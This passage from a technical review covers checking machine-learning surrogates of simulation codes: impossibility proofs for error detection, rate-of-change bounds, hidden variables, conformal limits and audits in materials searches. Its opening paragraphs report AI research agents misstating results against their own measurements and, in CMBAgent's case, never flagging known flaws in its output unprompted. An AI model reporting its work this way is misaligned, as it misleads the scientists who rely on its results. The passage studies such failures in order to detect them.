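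One agent correctly used its data to reject a false statement that Eulig had planted in the instructions. Later in the same run, it based its explanation on a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds in the muons' arrival times, although its own measurement at the shortest distance was 6.7 nanoseconds. An agent that handles one claim carefully may therefore still mishandle the next.

These agents called the simulation directly, so a surrogate's domain score could not have detected the problem. In some cases the agent had in effect extrapolated its claim from the detector distances that supported it to other distances. Eulig proposes using such a claim to predict the result for a setting that the agent did not use as support, then comparing the prediction with the simulation. If the agent normally uses a surrogate, the comparison should use the original code, because the claim may rest on the surrogate's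 errors.

This check flagged four of the seven cases. Flagging the other three required a comparison with a measurement already known to work, which would not be available for a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after labelling the cases, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new ones. The sample is also small, and Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 5.5, which Pires and colleagues used.

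Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent on 18 astrophysical tasks in *Plausible but Wrong*. Without access to specialised background material, its main failure was code that ran normally but produced plausible, incorrect numbers. On longer research tasks, it often reported physically inconsistent estimates without detecting the inconsistency. In a conference talk with the same title, Rawat (2026) added that the agent never warned about known problems in its own output without being asked. A flagging design that relied on the agent to report problems unprompted would therefore have received no warnings from CMBAgent.

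A separate checking program can catch many such errors. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tested a "Judge Agent" on simulation code written by a language model. Before the code runs, the judge checks that the units agree, the problem has a stable solution and the numerical method converges. After the run, it checks conservation laws, physical limits and how well the solution satisfies the equations. Over 134 test cases, the share of wrong answers that came with no warning fell from 42 per cent without the judge to 6 per cent with the early checks and 1.5 per cent with both sets of checks.

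Yang reports that the judge's false-positive rate was 1.4 per cent, or 1 of 72 tasks submitted by outside scientists. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 7.5 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure also excludes five other flags that were resolved only after consultation, so the judge interrupted people more often than it suggests. The judge also wrongly accepted 2 of 20 cases designed to mislead it, though later checks caught both. Yang works for the company developing the system, although an independent coordinator managed the 72 tasks.

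The judge can inspect the equations, the numerical method and the complete solution. But when a surrogate returns only a few performance figures, a gate has to rely mainly on the domain score and on runs of the original code.

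## What detection cannot guarantee

Every detector described so far depends on an assumption about how the simulation code behaves away from the surrogate's training runs. Without such an assumption, no detector can reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Two codes with the same training data

Suppose two codes simulate the density of water at different temperatures, one at a pressure of one atmosphere and the other at two. A user trains a surrogate on runs of each code between 20 and 95 °C. Over this range the codes' results differ by less than 0.01 per cent, so the two sets of training data can be treated as identical. Both produce the same surrogate, which predicts a density of about 951 kilograms per cubic metre at 110 °C. This is right for the second code, because water at two atmospheres boils at about 120 °C. It is wrong for the first code, where the water has turned to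 steam with a density of about 0.6 kilograms per cubic metre.

A detector built from these data is also the same for both codes, so at 110 °C it must either raise a false alarm for the second code or miss a bad prediction for the first.

The general proof has the same form. Let s be the surrogate, τ the tolerance and x* any input outside the training set. Choose two codes that match all the training runs but differ at x*:

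c₁(x*) = s(x*) and c₂(x*) = s(x*) + 2τ.

The prediction is exact for c₁ and outside the tolerance for c₂. The detector has the same training data, surrogate and query in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a detector that raises an alarm with probability p raises a false alarm for c₁ with probability p and misses the bad prediction for c₂ with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a detector that ignored the query.

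Numerical analysts use the same argument to show the limits of integration software, which evaluates a function at chosen points and stops when its error estimate is small enough. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) describes a test of three such programs. The researchers recorded the points where each program evaluated a function, then constructed another that was zero at all those points but not between them. With a requested error of at most 10⁻¹⁴, each program returned an integral of zero, which was wrong by 1.

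Having many unlabelled queries does not remove the limit either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a classifier's inputs change after training, even complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs does not determine its accuracy on the new inputs, unless some assumption fixes how the new outputs depend on them. One such assumption, on which weighted conformal error bars also rely, is that this relation stays the same and that all the new inputs lie where the old data had some density. A query outside the training region violates the second half.

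### What a limit on the rate of change buys

One useful assumption is that neither the code nor the surrogate changes too fast. Let x₀ be the training input nearest to the query x, d the distance between them, and e the surrogate's error at x₀. Suppose the surrogate's output changes by at most L_s per unit of distance and the code's by at most L_c. Going from s(x) to s(x₀), then to c(x₀), then to c(x) gives

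|s(x) − c(x)| ≤ L_s d + e + L_c d = e + (L_s + L_c)d.

If the training error is 0.01, the summed rate is 5 and the query is 0.1 from a training input, the error is at most 0.01 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.51. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.06 could accept only queries within 0.01 of a training input.

The bound is loose because it assumes that the surrogate and the code change in opposite directions at their maximum rates, whereas a good surrogate rises and falls with the code. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the rate at which the error itself changes, which is at most L_s + L_c and often much smaller. If the error changes at a rate of 0.2 instead of 5, the bound in the example falls from 0.51 to 0.03. Knuth and colleagues use this bound to define a trusted domain around the training data for a learned model of a robot's motion, and plan paths that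 stay inside it.

The bounds are also loose because new designs usually lie far from the training designs. If each of the laser's twelve inputs is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a new design typically lies at least 0.5 from the nearest of the 3,499 training designs. With a summed rate of 5, a distance of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the bound. Reducing that distance to 0.1 would take about 244 million (5¹²) times as many training designs.

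The training data cannot establish how fast a code's output can change with its inputs, because the output could change abruptly between any two runs. Knuth and colleagues estimate this rate from fresh samples of the true system. They find the steepest slope between pairs of samples in each of many batches, fit an extreme value distribution to these slopes, and take the upper end of a confidence interval. The stated confidence is exact only in the limit of very large batches, and the estimate applies only to the region they sampled.

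In *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013) obtain guarantees for numerical integration by assuming, in effect, that the function has no spikes narrower than a chosen width. The user has to justify that width from knowledge of the problem.

### Shocks and phase transitions

At one atmosphere, the density of liquid water falls by about 0.7 kilograms per cubic metre per degree near 95 °C. If the surrogate's prediction changes at the same rate, the two rates sum to 1.4. At 110 °C, 15 degrees beyond the last training run, the error bound is then about 21 kilograms per cubic metre plus the training error. The actual error is about 950, because the water has boiled and the rate measured in the liquid no longer applies.

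A user who knows about a sharp transition can include it in the rate, but the bound then becomes too large to be useful. Suppose an output jumps by 1 across a shock wave that the code spreads over a distance of 0.001. The rate is 1,000, so at a distance of 0.1 the bound is over 100, even though the output never changes by more than 1. If the jump has no width, no finite rate exists. A user who estimated the rate from runs spaced 0.1 apart would get only about 10 and could not tell from those runs that it was too low.

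One remedy is to train a separate surrogate on each side of the transition, which requires knowing where the transition lies.

### Known equations

Governing equations can rule out many of the codes that match the training data. For linear equations, the earlier bound divides the residual by the smallest singular value. More generally, a stability estimate limits how large the solution's error can be for a given residual. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) combines such estimates with bounds on the residual and on errors in the boundary and initial conditions to bound a neural operator's error without the true solution. This bound holds over a continuous domain rather than only at selected grid points.

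*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) applies a certificate to a surrogate that predicts both the electric fields in a device and its impedance. The certificate uses the predicted fields to compute a narrow interval that must contain the true impedance. The surrogate's direct prediction of the impedance was wrong by at most 0.9 per cent inside the training range and by 19 to 140 per cent outside it. This direct prediction fell outside the certified interval at every test point. Such certificates require a suitable stability estimate and a surrogate that outputs enough of the solution to check.

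### Hidden variables

The two water codes differ only in pressure, which is not an input to the surrogate. If the user trains it on runs from both codes, the data at 110 °C contain two densities for the same input. The average of the two, about 476, would be wrong by about 475 in both cases. More runs at that temperature would not help, and no distance score could detect the problem, because the query matches the training data exactly.

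Deng, Ho and colleagues found the same problem in a sodium vanadium phosphate used in batteries (*When Is Magnetic Information Needed in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, 2026). They kept the atoms fixed and started the quantum-mechanical calculation from different magnetic states. It converged to two solutions with almost equal energies but forces that differed by 29.5 millielectronvolts per ångström. A potential that receives only the positions and types of the atoms must be wrong by at least half that difference for one of the solutions.

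When Deng and colleagues added magnetic moments to the inputs, the force error on validation data fell from 204.7 to 85.8 millielectronvolts per ångström. CHGNet, another potential, is trained to predict the moments but does not take them as input, and it performed about as badly as the potential without magnetic information. Potentials without magnetic inputs still reproduced how ions move through the material and how the crystal vibrates, partly because errors on neighbouring atoms cancelled.

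The electric charge of a defect can also be a hidden variable. In *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects*, Wang, Mosquera-Lois and Walsh (2026) tested four general-purpose potentials on antimony selenide with one antimony atom missing. This vacancy can have five different charges, and the surrounding atoms settle differently for each. None of the potentials found the right structure for all five. Potentials that received the charge but had not trained on defects also failed. A potential that received the charge and had suitable training data found the right structures for a missing selenium atom in all five charge states.

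A surrogate that receives every relevant input can still discard information in how it describes them, as the features in GRACE do. *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (2020) gives pairs of different atomic arrangements with the same three-body description, which is built from the distances and angles around a central atom.

A user can look for hidden variables by holding the surrogate's inputs fixed, varying the code's other settings and comparing the outputs. If the training data already include a suspected variable, the user can check it without new runs, but this cannot reveal a variable that nobody recorded. Deng and colleagues did such a check by comparing the magnetic moments of atoms of the same element in similar surroundings. Their five datasets rank in the same order by the size of these differences as by how much magnetic input helped.

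### Error bars for each single input

Conformal error bars guarantee coverage only on average over inputs, but an engineer about to build one design would prefer a guarantee for that design. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that, if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input for every possible data distribution must produce error bars with infinite average width at almost every input. The reason resembles the two-codes argument. The calibration data almost never contain the exact query, and the output could jump there.

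A weaker guarantee could apply only to groups of inputs that make up at least a chosen share of all queries. Barber and colleagues prove that achieving this is essentially no easier than raising the average coverage until no such group can fall below the target. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of queries, the average miss rate has to be 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The user therefore needs 99.5 per cent error bars, which are usually much wider than 95 per cent ones and require at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19.

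The guarantee becomes practical if the user chooses a limited set of groups in advance, as Vakhshouri did with ranges of predicted growth rate. Barber and colleagues also consider using all spherical neighbourhoods of inputs as the groups, so that coverage holds on average among similar cases. Their method gives nearly the narrowest possible error bars of its type if the groups are simple relative to the amount of calibration data. For neighbourhoods in twelve dimensions that each contain a tenth of the queries, their condition suggests that achieving this takes more than 10,000 calibration runs.

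Another workaround is to assume that the distribution of outputs changes smoothly with the input. Nearby calibration cases then provide information about the query, and coverage at individual inputs approaches the target as data accumulate. This assumption fails at the same shocks and phase transitions as the bound on rates of change.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Conformal guarantees also require queries that resemble the calibration cases, so a detector that reliably recognises queries that don't would help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn this kind of detection in every situation. Learning here means that the algorithm's performance approaches the best available as familiar data accumulate, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They studied classifiers, but the difficulty is general because the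 detector learns only from familiar data and has to work on unfamiliar data of any kind.

Suppose familiar temperatures range from 0 to 100 °C and unfamiliar ones from 50 to 150 °C. A query at 70 °C could belong to either group. Whether to flag it depends on how common unfamiliar queries are, which cannot be estimated from familiar data.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of that work, shows that the problem can remain even when the two groups never overlap. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, because a network of fixed size cannot represent every boundary that might be needed.

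Detection becomes learnable under narrower assumptions. For example, if the familiar data have only finitely many possible distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that may appear with them. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which several of the negative results become positive.

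These theorems matter less for surrogates whose users choose the training inputs. For the laser, a range check can determine exactly whether a new design lies within the chosen limits.

### When a correct alarm does not help

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, tested whether reliability checks save computation in a search for new materials. Three interatomic potentials (MACE-MP, Orb V3 and CHGNet) were used to rank candidate crystals within each chemistry, a set of elements such as manganese, sodium and oxygen. The highest-ranked share in each chemistry then went to quantum-mechanical calculations. Sevi and Laulainen measured how many calculations this avoided while still finding 90 or 95 per cent of the stable or nearly stable crystals. The main test had 1,147 crystals in 15 chemistries.

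An initial novelty score, based on the Mahalanobis distance in each potential's latent space, separated 1,225 known crystals from 300 newer ones with an AUROC of 0.995 for MACE-MP, 0.998 for Orb V3 and 1.000 for CHGNet. But its rank correlation with the size of the energy error was only 0.32 for MACE-MP, −0.10 for Orb V3 and 0.16 for CHGNet. For Orb V3, crystals with higher novelty scores tended to have slightly smaller errors.

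The score still helped somewhat in choosing which chemistries to check. In a wider set of 35 chemistries, the potentials ranked crystals unreliably in five of the 105 combinations of potential and chemistry. Checking the ten chemistries with the highest average novelty found three of these five failures, compared with an average of 1.4 for ten random chemistries. The failures missed included the manganese-sodium-oxygen system, which ranked 24th for novelty because its crystals were familiar.

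Sevi and Laulainen then audited each chemistry directly. They ran quantum-mechanical calculations on ten random crystals and checked whether the potential had ordered each of the 45 pairs correctly. If fewer than 75 per cent were correct, they sent every crystal in that chemistry to the quantum code. The audit caught about 85 per cent of the unreliable combinations, with a false alarm rate of about 0.9 per cent. The table gives the audit's effect, in percentage points, on the share of calculations avoided, after counting the audit's own calculations.

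| Stable crystals to find | How often the target must be met | MACE-MP | Orb V3 | CHGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | on average | −3.3 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| 90% | in 95% of trials | −6.4 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 95% | on average | +3.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| 95% | in 95% of trials | −2.0 | −4.5 | −1.6 |

The audit usually wasted calculations because it had to cover all 15 chemistries and only one was unreliable. The two gains came from improving the results for that one, manganese-sodium-oxygen. The gain for MACE-MP became a loss of 9.1 points when the potential ranked crystals by predicted stability instead of formation energy.

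Using the ten calculations to correct the potential's energies did not help either. A correction for each element improved the ordering of crystals across all chemistries by more than 3 percentage points for MACE-MP and Orb V3. But it lowered the share of calculations avoided at the 95 per cent target by 3.3 and 2.2 points respectively, because the search compares crystals only within a chemistry.

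To find out why better information did not lead to better decisions, Sevi and Laulainen ran the search using the potential known to order each chemistry's crystals best. This still lost 3.7 points compared with using Orb V3 throughout. Average accuracy counts every pair equally, while the search depends mostly on the few most stable crystals. When the potentials ranked crystals by predicted stability, choosing the best potential for each chemistry gained 4.1 points at the 95 per cent target. Auditing ten crystals per chemistry more than cancelled this gain, even if the audit always identified the best potential.

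The evidence is limited because all five unreliable combinations came from three chemistries and the tests reused completed calculations. A larger test on 250 other chemistries used disagreement between the potentials to decide where to audit. Disagreement predicted where changing potentials would help, but acting on it changed the share of calculations avoided by only −0.04 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.72 to 2.47). In the main test, ranking crystals by predicted stability, without any reliability check, raised that share by 8 to 19 points.

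### Useful without a guarantee

The impossibility results rule out a method that works for every conceivable code and every kind of query, but an engineer needs one that works for a single code and has some idea of the queries to come. Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every shift, also developed one that often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new cases above the same threshold. Across various shifts in image and other datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

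A user can measure how often a detector misses bad predictions by testing it on a shift like the one expected. If future designs will have thicker layers, the user can train the surrogate without the thickest designs, run the simulation code on them, and count the surrogate's bad predictions that raise no alarm. The result applies only to similar shifts. Vakhshouri's tests on new plasma shapes, for example, do not show how the alarms would perform on a different tokamak.

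The user can also run the code on a random sample of accepted predictions. Checking only flagged predictions reveals false alarms but no misses. If 59 random checks find no bad prediction, the user can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of accepted predictions are bad. If three of 300 random checks find a bad prediction, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 2.6 per cent. The two-codes argument does not apply to these checks because they add new outputs from the code. For example, a single run at 110 °C would distinguish the two water codes.

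The limit is an average, so it does not identify which unchecked predictions are bad, and the user has to repeat the checks when the queries change. When a search picks the designs, the sample should come from the designs it picked, as in the audit by Ma and Zhao. For the laser, 300 checks would take Harold 100 minutes, but a code that needs 30 minutes per run would take 150 hours. The user might then have to settle for 59 checks and a weaker limit.
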